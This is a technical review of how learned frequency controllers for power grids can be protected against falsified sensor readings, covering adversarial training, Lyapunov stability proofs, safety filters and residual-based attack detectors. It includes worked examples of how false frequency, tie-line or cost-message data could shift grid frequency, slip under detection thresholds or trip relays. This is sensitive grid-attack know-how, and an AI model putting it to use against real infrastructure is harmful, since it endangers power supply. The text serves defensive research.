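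## Does training against attacks make a controller robust?

Adversarial training gives a controller deliberately false measurements while it learns, so that its commands still work when its readings are wrong. Outside power systems, some versions have made policies much harder to mislead, and others have had no effect or made them worse. For frequency control, the published tests are too weak to show which result to expect.

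### Training for the worst case

Ordinary training looks for the policy μ with the highest expected return, the discounted sum of its rewards. Adversarial training looks for the policy with the highest return under the worst perturbations that the attacker is allowed to make:

max over μ of { min over δ of E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …] }, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε at every step.

The agent receives o + δ and issues the command μ(o + δ), while the grid responds from its true state.

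Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) showed in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* that finding the most damaging attacker for a fixed policy is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, but finding the best policy under attack is harder. They proved that there may be no policy that is best in every state, and that a policy with some randomness can do better than any deterministic policy, the kind that DDPG and MADDPG learn.

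They also proved that the attacker can reduce the return by at most a constant times the largest change a perturbation can cause in the policy's action probabilities. For the discount factor of 0.995 that Dini and colleagues use, the constant is about 80,000 times the largest one-step reward. The return can vary by at most 400 times that reward, so the theorem is informative only if perturbations change the probabilities by less than about half a percentage point. The theorem guarantees almost nothing in practice, but it gives designers a reason to prefer policies whose commands change little under perturbation.

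### One training step

Dini and colleagues approach the max-min problem by retraining agents that can already control the grid. At each step of retraining:

1. Each agent's actor computes a command from its true observation.
2. The training program finds the direction in which a change to the observation lowers the critic's estimate fastest, and shifts the observation a distance ε that way: δ = −ε∇Q/‖∇Q‖, where ∇Q is the gradient with respect to the observation.
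3. The actor computes a new command from the shifted observation, and the simulated grid receives this command.
4. The program stores the true observations, the commands the grid received, the rewards and the next true observations.
5. The program draws a random batch of 256 stored steps and updates the critics and actors as in ordinary MADDPG.

The shift in step 2 may not be harmful, because the critic treats the observations as the grid's true state. Its gradient therefore points towards a state that would be worse for the grid. An attacker cannot change the true state, so they need a reading that leads to a worse command in the state the grid is already in. Zhang and colleagues pointed out this error in an earlier attack, which Dini and colleagues cite as a source for theirs.

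A one-step example shows the difference. Suppose the deviation is −0.10, the actor corrects 80 per cent of the deviation it reads, and the reward is minus the square of what remains. The command is 0.08, which leaves −0.02. With the command held at 0.08, a larger deviation would lower the reward, so the formula with ε = 0.01 shifts the reading to −0.11. The actor then issues 0.088, which leaves only −0.012, so the intended attack improves control. A shift the other way, to −0.09, gives a command of 0.072 and leaves −0.028.

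A more basic problem is that step 5, as published, updates the actor and critic using the true observations. The critic learns how good the mistaken commands were, and the actor learns the best command for an accurate reading. Nothing directly teaches the actor to respond well to a false one. Unless the code differs from the published algorithm, retraining mainly gives the agents experience of recovering from bad commands.

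Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, tested a similar arrangement on simple navigation tasks and on balancing a pole on a cart. Their agents gathered experience under attack but learned from the true states with the ordinary update. When attacked, these agents did about as well as agents trained without attacks.

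Most of the protection in their experiments came from a rule the agent applied in operation. The agent tracked every true state consistent with its readings and past actions, and chose the action with the best worst-case value across those states. This took more computation, and in one navigation task it made the agent too cautious without an attacker. The result is a reason to doubt the MADDPG retraining but does not test it, because these agents chose among a few fixed actions.

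### The test on the 39-bus system

The original agents trained for 1,000 ordinary episodes. Random errors in one area's readings disrupted their control, and the disruption continued for several seconds after the errors stopped because the agents observe the integral of ACE.

False readings can distort the integral directly, and the wrong commands they cause also produce real errors that add to it. When the readings become accurate again, the accumulated value remains until ACE of the opposite sign has cancelled it. Suppose the integral uses the false tie-line readings, and these have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.02 pu every 0.1 seconds. After a minute, or 600 steps, the integral would typically be off by

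0.02 × 0.1 × √600 ≈ 0.05 pu-seconds.

If the true ACE then averages 0.01 pu in the other direction, the integral takes five seconds to recover. Meanwhile, the agent keeps responding to an error that no longer exists.

The researchers then retrained the agents for 100 episodes with the perturbed observations. In the final test, all three areas had random errors from the same distribution as before, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The plots show that the retrained agents kept frequency deviations small under these errors and behaved much like the original agents did without errors.

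This is some evidence of lower sensitivity to noise, because random errors had badly disrupted the original agents. It does not show robustness to an attacker, because the agents were trained on perturbations chosen from the critic's gradient but tested on random errors, which usually do much less harm than deliberate ones.

A test that uses only random errors can miss a policy's vulnerability to attack. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, attacked policies that controlled simulated robots. An ordinary policy for a four-legged robot scored 5,381 without an attack, 5,329 with random errors, and −3,107 under the worst attack with the same perturbation bound.

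The results are given only as plots, so it is hard to judge how large the improvement is or how much it would vary if the training were repeated. The paper also does not give the value of ε, although it states that ε and the number of retraining episodes strongly affect performance without an attack. It does not compare the retrained agents with agents given 100 more ordinary episodes, so some of the improvement could come from longer training.

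### Adding a denoising network

*Load Frequency Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Attacks*, a 2023 study of a single area, considers an attacker who falsifies the frequency measurement. Its defence combines adversarial training with stacked denoising autoencoders, which are neural networks trained to recover clean inputs from corrupted ones.

A denoiser can remove errors that look unlike normal readings, such as rapid jitter, but it cannot reliably remove a slow false drift, which looks like an ordinary change in demand. It might also smooth away a rare but real disturbance. The study's abstract reports that simulations support the method, but it gives no figures and does not separate the effect of the denoiser from that of adversarial training.

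### Results from grid operation and voltage control

Studies of other grid tasks give clearer numbers. In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) attacked winning agents from Learning to Run a Power Network, a competition in which agents reroute power and adjust generators to prevent blackouts. The attacker disconnected power lines at most once every 50 five-minute steps and left the agents' measurements accurate.

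The researchers trained an attacker against one of these agents, then kept the attacker fixed and retrained the agent against it. They also retrained copies of the agent against random line disconnections. The table gives scores on part of a 118-bus network. Taking no action when there is no attack scores 0, and ideal operation scores 100.

| Agent's retraining | No attack | Random disconnections | Learned attacker |
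|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2 | −72.1 | −76.5 |
| Against random disconnections | 42.2 | −60.2 | −85.7 |
| Against the learned attacker | 56.3 | −24.1 | −39.0 |

Retraining against the learned attacker helped in every test. Without an attack, the retrained agent completed every three-day test run. Under the learned attack, it kept the grid running for about 28 hours on average, up from four hours before retraining, so the defence delayed blackouts but did not prevent them. Retraining against random disconnections helped a little against random disconnections but gave no protection against the learned attacker. The wind-farm controllers described earlier showed the same pattern with false sensor readings.

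*Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* is closer to the frequency problem because its attacker falsifies measurements. The agent adjusts equipment on a simulated 123-bus network once an hour. The attacker can change each voltage reading by up to 0.1 pu, twice the permitted voltage deviation. The study compares the fast gradient sign method with projected gradient descent (PGD), a stronger method that takes several small steps.

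Over 50 simulated days, an agent without adversarial training allowed 650 voltage violations with no attack, 3,000 under the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and 5,437 under projected gradient descent (PGD). An agent trained against FGSM allowed none under that attack but 257 under PGD. An agent trained against PGD allowed none under either attack. With no attack, both adversarially trained agents also scored slightly better than the original.

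The improvement is large, but the original agent was a weak baseline because it allowed hundreds of violations even with accurate readings. The test attacks used the same bound and settings as the training attacks, so the study does not show how the agent would handle a larger or different attack. Voltage control may also be easier to protect than frequency control. The agent observes its equipment's previous settings as well as the voltage, and may have learned to rely less on the voltage readings. A frequency controller must use the frequency reading, and it acts often enough for its mistakes to accumulate within seconds.

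### Why more protection can mean slower control

Like the leaky integral controller described earlier, a controller trained against attacks can become harder to mislead by responding less to its measurements. Suppose the true deviation is at most X, the reading is wrong by at most ε, and the command corrects a fraction k of the reading. The largest deviation that can remain is

X(1 − k) + kε.

This is lowest at k = 1, a full correction, if ε is smaller than X, and at k = 0, no correction, if ε is larger. With deviations of up to 0.05 Hz, a controller trained for errors of up to 0.02 Hz should therefore correct fully, but one trained for errors of up to 0.06 Hz should do nothing. Real training covers deviations of many sizes, so a large error bound is more likely to make the controller sluggish than passive.

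Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation*, analysed the trade-off between robustness and normal performance for linear controllers. They found that a robust controller gives up little normal performance when it has good control over every part of the system's behaviour. It may therefore have to give up more in an area whose generators have little influence on some of the area's oscillations.

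With neural networks, difficulties in training further reduce normal performance. In the robot tasks of Li and colleagues, adversarial training greatly improved the worst-case score but lowered the normal score by 32 to 72 per cent. They argue that training against strong attackers easily gets stuck at policies that are robust but perform poorly. In theory, the best normal policy can also be the most robust one, but their version of this result assumes that perturbations never change which action is best. Frequency control does not meet this assumption, because the best command usually changes with the frequency deviation.

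The perturbation bound is also hard to choose because a false reading that matters little in normal operation could make recovery impossible just after a power station fails. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) warns that an unrestricted attacker can produce disturbances so large that they dominate training. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, instead adjust the attack's strength to the situation, so that the agent can still earn a set share of the reward that the worst attack would take away. Policies trained with intermediate values of that share withstood a wide range of perturbations and kept their normal performance.

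### When a weak attack makes a defence look good

A controller may withstand an attack because it is robust or only because the attack was poor. In 2020 tests by Zhang and colleagues, an ordinary policy for a two-legged walking robot lost less than 1 per cent of its score under an attack guided by the critic from its training. A stronger attack with the same perturbation bound cut the score by 80 per cent. A critic that has learned inaccurate values can make a vulnerable policy look safe, because attacks that rely on that critic fail.

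The policy may then learn very little from training against such an attack. Zhang and colleagues applied critic-based adversarial training to DDPG, the single-agent method that MADDPG extends. Under the strongest attack, agents that had been attacked at every training step scored lower than ordinary DDPG agents in four of five tasks and only marginally higher in the fifth.

Their alternative penalises the policy during training according to how much a perturbation within the bound can change its command at most. When balancing an inverted pendulum, an ordinary DDPG agent's score fell from 1,000 to 92 under the strongest attack, while an agent trained with one version of the penalty still scored 1,000. In a frequency controller, too strong a penalty would also weaken the response to real frequency deviations.

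A later study by some of the same researchers, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), alternated between training the agent and training an attacker. The best version also used the penalty and gave the agent a memory of past observations. On a simulated running robot, an ordinary policy scored 7,117 normally and −660 under the worst attack. The best version scored 6,157 normally, about 13 per cent less, but 4,806 under the worst attack. No published frequency study has shown a comparable result against attackers this strong.

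### Designing a convincing test

A convincing test would start with a new attacker trained against the finished controller, because the controller may have learned to resist only the attacker it trained with. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) does this with the controller's parameters frozen, and repeats the experiment with five random seeds. Zhang and colleagues (2021) went further. For each training method, they trained 21 agents and attacked them with six types of attack, including hundreds of separately trained attackers. They then reported the worst result for the agent with median robustness. An operator would also need to run these attacks on the exact networks it planned to use, since they might be weaker than a tested agent trained in the same way.

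On the 39-bus system, the attackers should falsify the frequency and tie-line readings within several bounds, stated in hertz and megawatts, and some of these bounds should be larger than those used in training. The simulation should continue after the attack until the integral has recovered. Two more groups of agents would help explain any improvement. One would train for 100 more ordinary episodes, and the other would be retrained with random errors of the same size as the deliberate ones. All the agents should also face sudden load changes without an attack, to show whether they respond slowly.

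*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that an average robustness score gives no information about the cases that are easiest to attack. On a grid, those might be hours with low inertia or with generators already near their limits, so testers should search for such conditions and report the results for them separately.

Even a thorough search can miss the worst attack. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) covers methods that prove a minimum level of performance for every perturbation within a bound. For frequency control, the proof would have to establish a limit on the largest frequency deviation, not only a minimum total reward, because a run with a good total could still include one dip deep enough to trip a relay.

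## Can a controller be built so that stability is guaranteed?

Engineers can build a learned controller that is guaranteed to be stable as long as the real grid fits the assumptions of the stability proof. The proof covers every case those assumptions allow, not just the cases someone has tested in simulation. Most published proofs for learned frequency controllers assume accurate measurements, but for the simplest kind of controller, a short calculation extends the proof to false measurements.

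### Lyapunov's method in one area

Lyapunov's method proves stability without solving the equations of motion. An engineer looks for an energy-like quantity that is zero at equilibrium and positive everywhere else, then shows that it always falls over time.

Let ω be the frequency deviation, written Δf in earlier sections, and let the controller cut the area's generation by u(ω). If the generators respond instantly, the swing equation is

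M dω/dt = p − Dω − u(ω),

where p is any surplus of power. A jump in demand makes p negative. With p = 0, choose

V = ½Mω².

The rate of change of V is ω times M dω/dt, so

dV/dt = −Dω² − ωu(ω).

Suppose that u is zero when the deviation is zero and rises with the frequency, as in ordinary droop, where u = kω. Then u always has the same sign as ω, so ωu(ω) is never negative and V falls until the deviation is gone. The controller can only add to the effect of the damping. With M = 10 seconds and D = 1, any deviation therefore shrinks by at least 63 per cent every 10 seconds under any such controller.

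After a lasting change in demand, the frequency settles at a new deviation ω* that satisfies p = Dω* + u(ω*). The right-hand side rises with ω*, so there is only one such value. Measuring the energy from there, with V = ½M(ω − ω*)², gives

dV/dt = −D(ω − ω*)² − (ω − ω*)(u(ω) − u(ω*)).

The last product is never negative, again because u rises. A response with the right sign would not be enough here, because if it grew at first and then dropped steeply at larger deviations, the frequency could settle at a second, much larger deviation.

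### Building the rule into a neural network

In *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control*, Cui, Jiang and Zhang extend this argument to a network of generators and inverters. Each inverter's controller receives only the local frequency. Their V also includes the energy associated with power flows between buses, which depend on the difference in voltage angle across each line. They prove that if every controller's output rises with its local frequency, the grid returns to equilibrium from any state in which all these angle differences are below 90 degrees. The result does not depend on the grid's inertia, damping or layout, so an error in the operator's estimate of inertia would not invalidate it.

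The controllers are neural networks that can represent only functions of this kind. For positive deviations, the output is

u(ω) = q₁ max(ω, 0) + q₂ max(ω − b₂, 0) + q₃ max(ω − b₃, 0) + …

with each threshold b larger than the one before. This is a line made of straight pieces, and its slope changes at each threshold. The slope of any piece is the sum of the q values up to that point. With q values of 20, −15 and 25, for example, the slopes are 20, 5 and 30. The training program adjusts the slopes themselves, keeps them from going negative, and works out the q values from them. A mirrored set of terms covers negative deviations, and a final step limits the output to the power available. Cui, Jiang and Zhang also prove that such a network, given enough terms, can closely approximate any reasonably smooth rising function through zero.

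Because the rule is part of the network's structure, it holds regardless of the data the network learns from. Poisoned rewards could teach such a controller to respond too weakly or too strongly, but not in the wrong direction. To make the controller do that, an attacker would have to change the code that enforces the rule.

In Cui, Jiang and Zhang's tests on the 39-bus system, their constrained controller kept the system stable, whereas the unconstrained network mentioned earlier produced very large oscillations. Over a range of starting conditions, a combined measure of frequency deviation and control effort was about 11 per cent lower with their controller than with droop control with optimised settings.

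The tests are encouraging because they used a more detailed generator model than the proof, including governors and the delay in measuring frequency. The proof leaves out those delays, so a very steep response can satisfy the rule and still become unstable once governors and turbines take time to act, as the earlier calculation of the limit on k showed. The training program could easily cap the slopes too, but engineers would need a separate proof that the cap was low enough.

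The proof also assumes that power lines have no resistance. Cui and Zhang studied lines with losses, for which no suitable energy formula is known. Their controllers had the same rising structure, yet the one trained without a further stability penalty diverged after the loss of two lines. The structure alone therefore does not guarantee stability on a realistic network.

To fix this, Cui and Zhang trained a second neural network to act as V. They sampled states of the grid under ordinary droop control and adjusted this network until V was lowest at equilibrium and falling in about 99.9 per cent of the samples. They then penalised the controller during training whenever V failed to fall fast enough. This controller passed the tests that the other had failed, but penalising it on sampled states does not prove stability. They leave checking the condition at every point in a region to future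 work.

### Extending the proof to false readings

All of these results assume that each controller receives the true frequency. Suppose instead that an attacker can shift the reading by any amount up to ε. The controller receives ω + e, where e is between −ε and ε, and with no load disturbance

dV/dt = −Dω² − ωu(ω + e).

If the deviation ω is at least ε in either direction, the reading cannot have the opposite sign, so the controller does not add generation when the frequency is high or cut it when the frequency is low. V therefore falls whenever the deviation is ε or larger, and the deviation ends within ε. If the attacker can shift the reading by at most 0.05 Hz, the frequency on a 60 Hz grid ends between 59.95 and 60.05 Hz.

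This holds even if the attacker knows every parameter of the network and picks a new error at every instant, and no matter how steep the network's response is. A steep response lets the attacker change the command a lot, but the command can have the wrong sign only while the true deviation is smaller than ε.

The bound limits the frequency but not its rate of change. If a steep controller can swing its output by 0.1 pu inside that narrow band, the frequency can change at 0.1/M pu per second, which is 0.6 Hz per second with M = 10 and 3 Hz per second with M = 2. Some generators have relays that trip at such rates, so an attacker might disconnect a generator while the frequency stayed close to 60 Hz.

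With a disturbance p, and a deviation of at least ε, the same reasoning gives

dV/dt ≤ |ω|(|p| − D|ω|).

V now falls whenever |ω| is greater than both ε and |p|/D, so the deviation ends at or below the larger of the two. This bound is correct but of little use, because the calculation uses only the direction of the controller's response and ignores its strength. With D = 1, a load step of 0.1 pu gives |p|/D = 0.1 pu, or 6 Hz, which is the deviation the area would have with no controller.

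A minimum strength gives a much better bound. Suppose that the response to any reading is at least k times that reading, up to the size of the disturbance. When the true deviation is larger than ε, the controller then corrects at least k(|ω| − ε), and V falls as long as

|ω| > (|p| + kε)/(D + k).

The final deviation is at most this value or ε, whichever is larger. For the worked example, with |p| = 0.1, D = 1, k = 20 and a reading error of up to 0.05 Hz, the bound is 0.0056 pu, or 0.33 Hz. Without an attack the deviation would be 0.29 Hz, so the attacker can lower the final frequency from 59.71 to 59.67 Hz at worst. With ordinary droop, a constant error of 0.05 Hz is enough to cause this deviation, and no other sequence of errors within that limit can produce a larger lasting one.

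The calculation covers one area with no delay in its equipment and no integral action. With integral action, the command depends on past readings, so the command can have the wrong sign even when the sign of the current reading is correct.

In a grid with several areas, an attacker can also make an area whose own frequency deviation is below ε respond in the wrong direction while a neighbour is swinging widely. If the area's response is linear and its deviation is ε/2, a false reading of −ε/2 makes its controller add energy at a rate of kε²/4. Each addition is small, but an attacker who timed them well might sustain a poorly damped oscillation between areas. Ruling that out would require a separate proof for the connected system.

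### Adding integral control and messages

To remove the offset that such a controller leaves, Jiang, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Frequency Control*, add an integral term and let neighbouring buses exchange messages about cost. If all n buses have the same cost function, each one updates an integral s by

ds/dt = −2πf₀ω − Σ Q(c − c′).

Here f₀ is the grid's planned frequency, c is the bus's own marginal cost (the cost of supplying slightly more power), c′ is the marginal cost a neighbour reports, and Q is the weight of the link between them. The sum is over all neighbours. A neural network with the same rising structure as before converts s into extra power.

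The integrals can stop changing only when the frequency is back at its planned value and all marginal costs are equal, which is also the cheapest way to share the work. To see why, add the equations for all n buses. If one bus subtracts a cost difference, its neighbour adds the same amount, so the messages cancel and leave

0 = −2πf₀nω.

Jiang and colleagues prove that the grid converges to this state, again for lines without losses and angle differences below 90 degrees. On the 39-bus system, the design returned the frequency to its planned value after demand rose suddenly at three buses. They compared the design only with a grid that has no added control, so the results do not show whether the learned part did better than the conventional linear version. They leave robustness to unmodelled dynamics to future work.

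The proof assumes that every message is true. Suppose that an attacker adds a constant m to the cost that one bus receives over a link of weight Q. The messages no longer cancel, and if the grid still settles, it does so at

ω = Qm/(2πf₀n).

If the neighbour's cost appears too high, the bus produces too much power and the frequency ends above its planned value. The shift is smaller on a larger grid, but it grows in proportion to m, and the design does not limit the values a bus accepts. The convergence proof also does not cover messages that change over time. An attacker could use such messages to keep the grid from settling.

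False frequency readings do less harm in this design. If each bus has a constant sensor error, the same sum shows that the frequency deviation settles at minus the average error. One sensor that reads 0.1 Hz too high among 39 buses lowers the frequency by less than 0.003 Hz. Weitenberg and colleagues found that integral controllers with different sensor errors have no steady state if they exchange no messages. Messages give them a steady state, but the buses' marginal costs are then unequal, and the bus whose sensor reads too high produces too little power. The messages also give an attacker another channel to falsify.

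### Joining structure and adversarial training

*A Hybrid Monotonic Neural Network Approach*, which describes the multi-area design mentioned earlier, uses DDPG to train an agent with this rising structure on observations perturbed by the fast gradient sign method. According to the abstract, the structure lets the network satisfy Lyapunov's conditions, and the adversarial training further improves its resistance to attack. The study reports better performance than existing learned controllers on the 39-bus system, but the abstract gives no figures.

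According to the paper, the stability proof depends on the relation between the frequency deviation and the controller's command. The controller's resistance to false readings, by contrast, comes from training and was shown in simulation, against the same type of attack used in training.

A monotonic structure alone may not be enough to guarantee stability when tie-line readings can be false. Suppose an area's frequency is 0.3 Hz too low (−0.005 pu), its β is 21, and its tie-line power is on schedule. Its ACE is −0.105 pu, so it needs more generation. A false tie-line reading of 0.12 pu raises the ACE to 0.015 pu, and a controller that responds to ACE will cut generation, even if its response is monotonic. To account for such errors, a proof would need separate error bounds for the frequency and tie-line readings.

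### Copying an expert under a stability constraint

*Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* includes some of the delays that the monotonic proof leaves out. The four state variables in its model of a diesel and wind microgrid are the diesel generator's speed, mechanical power and governor valve position, and the wind turbine's rotor speed. The controller temporarily draws extra power from the spinning wind turbine after an imbalance.

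The expert in this case is an optimisation program. For each sampled disturbance, it calculates the smallest wind-turbine effort that keeps the frequency above a set limit. This calculation requires advance information about the disturbance, which a real controller does not have. The neural network learns to produce the same commands from the four state variables alone.

The stability proof uses V = xᵀPx, a weighted combination of squares and products of the four variables in x. The network's nonlinear parts make the proof difficult because engineers cannot check every possible input. But the output of a function such as tanh always lies between zero and its input, so the proof can treat the function as multiplying its input by an unknown number between 0 and 1. The requirement that V fall at every step then becomes a matrix inequality that covers all these multipliers at once. The training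 program alternates between bringing the network closer to the expert and finding values that satisfy the inequality, until the results of the two steps agree.

In a detailed simulation of a 33-node microgrid, the controller kept the lowest frequency at about the 59.5 Hz limit after sudden imbalances of 0.65 to 0.75 MW. Without it, the largest imbalance pushed the frequency below that limit. In a second test, two such controllers at different buses used only local measurements, and both generators stayed within the limit.

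The proof is narrower than the title suggests. It shows that the simplified linear model returns to equilibrium when there is no further disturbance, but not that the frequency stays above 59.5 Hz on the way. In some tests on the simplified model, the frequency fell slightly below this limit because the network did not copy the expert perfectly. The researchers suggest setting a more cautious limit to allow for this.

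The proof also assumes true values for all four variables. An engineer could extend it to false readings, because a network of this kind turns a bounded reading error into a bounded error in the command, and the simplified model would then end up in some region around equilibrium. The study does not calculate the size of that region, which matters because the controller uses as little effort as possible and lets the frequency fall almost to the 59.5 Hz limit. Even a small false reading that weakened its response could take the frequency below that limit.

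### Correcting unsafe commands

A safety filter checks each command before it reaches the generators and replaces any unsafe command with the nearest safe one. It requires no proof about the neural network, so it suits controllers that are too complex for the methods above, such as the transformer of Yang and colleagues. They leave the transformer's safety and robustness to future work.

Many filters use a control barrier function, which measures how far the grid is from a limit. Suppose that the frequency deviation must not fall below −L. The filter requires

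dω/dt ≥ −α(ω + L),

where α is a positive constant. The closer the frequency is to the limit, the more slowly it may fall, and at the limit it may not fall at all. If g is the commanded increase in generation, the swing equation turns this into a minimum command:

g ≥ −p + Dω − αM(ω + L).

Suppose an area has M = 10, D = 1 and α = 1 per second, with a limit of 59.5 Hz and a shortfall of 0.1 pu. When the frequency is 59.7 Hz, the minimum command is 0.1 − 0.005 − 0.033 ≈ 0.062 pu. The filter passes a learned command of 0.08 pu unchanged and raises one of 0.03 pu to 0.062 pu.

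This guarantee applies to the frequency reading that the filter receives. If the reading is 0.1 Hz too high, the filter calculates a minimum of only 0.047 pu. If the learned commands then stay too weak, the reading would settle near 59.5 Hz and the true frequency near 59.4 Hz. The designer can allow for this error by raising the filter's limit by ε, but the filter would then intervene more often.

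A harder problem is that the filter also needs the shortfall p, which usually has to be estimated from how fast the frequency is changing. *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (2026) warns that calculating this rate directly from the frequency estimate can amplify measurement noise. An attacker could exploit the same weakness. A false change of 0.02 Hz over 0.1 seconds gives a false rate of 0.2 Hz per second, from which the filter in the example would calculate an imbalance of 0.033 pu. A small bound on the reading error therefore does not guarantee a small error in the estimated shortfall.

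The generators must also be able to deliver the corrected command. If only 0.05 pu of extra power is available, no command in the example is safe. Mo and Liu (2025) address this for several areas with a corrector that adjusts setpoints to keep frequencies within bounds without exceeding any generator's capacity. Their underlying controller uses optimisation, not learning, so this kind of filter does not depend on how the original command was produced.

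How fast the filter acts also matters. Yang and colleagues' controller acts every 4 seconds, so in a low-inertia microgrid, a filter that checked only its commands would be too slow to prevent the first dip in frequency. The filter would have to run in the inverters, as *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* proposes for primary control. The same review suggests a slower filter for AGC, to keep power flows on transmission lines within their limits.

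AdapSafe2 (Wan and Sun, 2025) is a learned controller with a safety certificate, designed for several grid areas. It follows *AdapSafe*, an earlier certified controller by Wan, Sun and colleagues. Yang and colleagues group AdapSafe2 with studies that use techniques such as control barrier functions and meta-learning, which trains a controller to adapt quickly to new conditions. They say these studies aim to handle uncertain parameters and defend against cyberattacks.

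AdapSafe2 is described in its title as "prior-free", which suggests that it does not need a model of the grid in advance. A filter without such a model has to learn how the grid responds, so its guarantee depends on the accuracy of what it learns. If the true inertia in the example were 5.8 seconds instead of 10, the minimum command would be 0.076 pu, and a filter that still used 10 seconds would let weaker commands through. False measurements could cause such an error, and they could also mislead the filter directly. A certificate would cover attacked measurements only if it allowed for both effects, and the description by Yang and colleagues does not establish that AdapSafe2's certificate does so.

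## Can a monitor detect an attack and hand over to a safe controller?

The stability proofs and safety filters described so far work only if readings are accurate or their errors are limited. A monitor is meant to enforce such a limit. It compares each reading with an estimate of what the reading should be and raises an alarm when the two disagree. It then either replaces the reading with the estimate or hands over to a simpler, trusted controller. In simulation, monitors often catch the attacks their designers prepared, but false alarms and the handover cause further problems.

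### Comparing a reading with a prediction

The gap between a reading y and its predicted value ŷ is the residual:

r = y − ŷ

A residual test raises an alarm when the size of the residual r reaches a threshold. Control centres have long used such tests to reject bad data, mainly gross errors from faulty telemetry.

An area's inertia determines how fast its frequency falls after a given power shortfall. Suppose the frequency reading in an isolated area with inertia M = 10 seconds drops by 0.05 Hz in 0.1 seconds. A real fall at that rate, 0.5 Hz or 0.0083 pu per second, would need a sudden shortfall of 10 × 0.0083 = 0.083 pu. If no generator has tripped and no large load has connected, the reading is probably false.

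A constant error is harder to find, because a frequency reading alone cannot distinguish it from a change in demand. The turbines provide a second source of information, since each governor responds to the speed of its own generator. Take the earlier example of a sensor that reads 0.05 Hz too high, so that an integral controller holds the true frequency at 59.95 Hz. With a 5 per cent droop, the governors add

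(0.05/60)/0.05 ≈ 0.017 pu

to the power that the control centre has requested. If the frequency really were 60 Hz, they would add nothing. A monitor with accurate readings of turbine output could therefore detect the error and calculate the true frequency. It would miss an error that left the frequency within the governors' deadband.

An observer does this kind of calculation continuously. It runs a model of the grid alongside the real grid, gives the model the same commands, and uses the measurements to correct the model's state. An unknown input observer also estimates signals that no sensor measures, such as a change in demand or a false value added to a reading. If those signals can vary freely, the observer needs at least as many independent measurements as unknown signals.

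A residual test can limit the damage from errors it misses. If the frequency estimate is accurate, a threshold of 0.03 Hz keeps undetected errors below 0.03 Hz, so the threshold acts as the attacker's perturbation bound ε. But false data can also distort the estimate, and some simulated attacks have evaded detectors that rely on a model of the grid.

An autoencoder needs no such model. It is a neural network that compresses a stretch of data and then tries to reconstruct it. Engineers train it only on data from normal operation, so it reconstructs familiar patterns well and unfamiliar ones badly. A large reconstruction error therefore raises an alarm, which shows that the data are unusual but not whether they are false or dangerous.

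### Training a detector on generated attacks

A detector can learn to recognise dangerous events from labelled examples, but grid operators have few records of real attacks. Mohamed and Kundur (2024) used their attacking agent to generate examples. They kept the agent exploring for longer than usual so that it would produce a wide variety of attacks on a simulated microgrid.

The resulting 4,000 records fell into four equal classes: normal operation, attacks that tripped no relay, attacks that tripped a frequency relay, and attacks that tripped a rate-of-change relay. Each record contained the measured frequency and the governor's control signal, sampled every 0.05 seconds. The researchers trained a neural network with a memory of earlier samples to classify the records, and kept 30 per cent of them for testing. The network classified 98.4 per cent of the test records correctly.

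They compared the detector with an autoencoder on two simpler questions. The detector scored 99.8 per cent and the autoencoder 100 per cent on whether a record was normal. The detector scored 98.6 per cent and the autoencoder 74.5 per cent on whether an event would trip a relay.

The second comparison makes the autoencoder look worse than it is. About a quarter of the 1,200 test records were attacks that tripped nothing. An autoencoder correctly flags these as abnormal, but the comparison counts each one as a wrong prediction of a trip, so even a perfect anomaly detector would have scored only about 75 per cent. The result does show that labelled attacks are useful to an operator who wants to act only on dangerous events. By the study's counts, the trained detector made 17 errors on this question, classifying 16 harmless attacks as dangerous and missing one dangerous attack.

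Mohamed and Kundur propose using the autoencoder and the trained detector together. The autoencoder would let normal data through, and the detector would decide which of the remaining events needed action. This combination also scored 98.6 per cent.

The test attacks came from the same generator as the training attacks, so these scores do not measure how well the detector would handle a different attacker. The researchers acknowledge that their data do not cover every attack that could cause a failure. They also do not report how long before a trip the detector would raise an alarm. Their training runs lasted at most 15 seconds, so a useful warning would have to come within seconds.

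Whether an attacker is new can greatly affect how well a detector works. Chen and colleagues trained two droop detectors, one jointly with an attacker and one on a fixed set of attacks. The jointly trained detector did better against new attackers but worse against most constant attacks. In the run they examine most closely, both detectors caught an attack that stayed on one inverter, but the jointly trained one did better when the attacker switched rapidly between inverters. Training on a library of known attacks therefore remains useful alongside joint training.

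### Correcting the input

Once a monitor has raised an alarm, the least disruptive response is to replace the suspect reading and leave the controller in charge. Oshnoei, Peykarporsan and colleagues, in *A Novel Model-Free Defense Scheme for Power Systems Stability Under Cyber Attacks*, describe the whole sequence:

1. An observer estimates the area's frequency from the measurements and the control commands.
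2. A detector subtracts the estimate from the received reading.
3. If the difference reaches 0.03, apparently in hertz, the monitor blocks the reading and sends the estimate to the controller.
4. When the difference falls below the threshold, the controller receives the reading again.

The controller is a conventional proportional-integral one, and a DDPG reinforcement learning agent tunes only the observer. In real-time simulations of a two-area system with four generators, false readings drove the frequency far from 60 Hz without the defence. The defence kept it close to 60 Hz, and closer than another published defence did.

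Most of the false readings in these tests were wrong by several tenths of a hertz, more than ten times the threshold, and each attack lasted only a few seconds. According to the published equations, the observer corrects its estimate using the frequency signal that the attacker falsifies. The paper does not make clear how the estimate would stay accurate through a long attack, and it reports no false-alarm rate. Oshnoei and colleagues argue that a malfunction of their scheme would leave ordinary frequency control unchanged because the scheme runs in parallel with it. That is true if the detector misses an attack, but after a false alarm the controller acts on the estimate.

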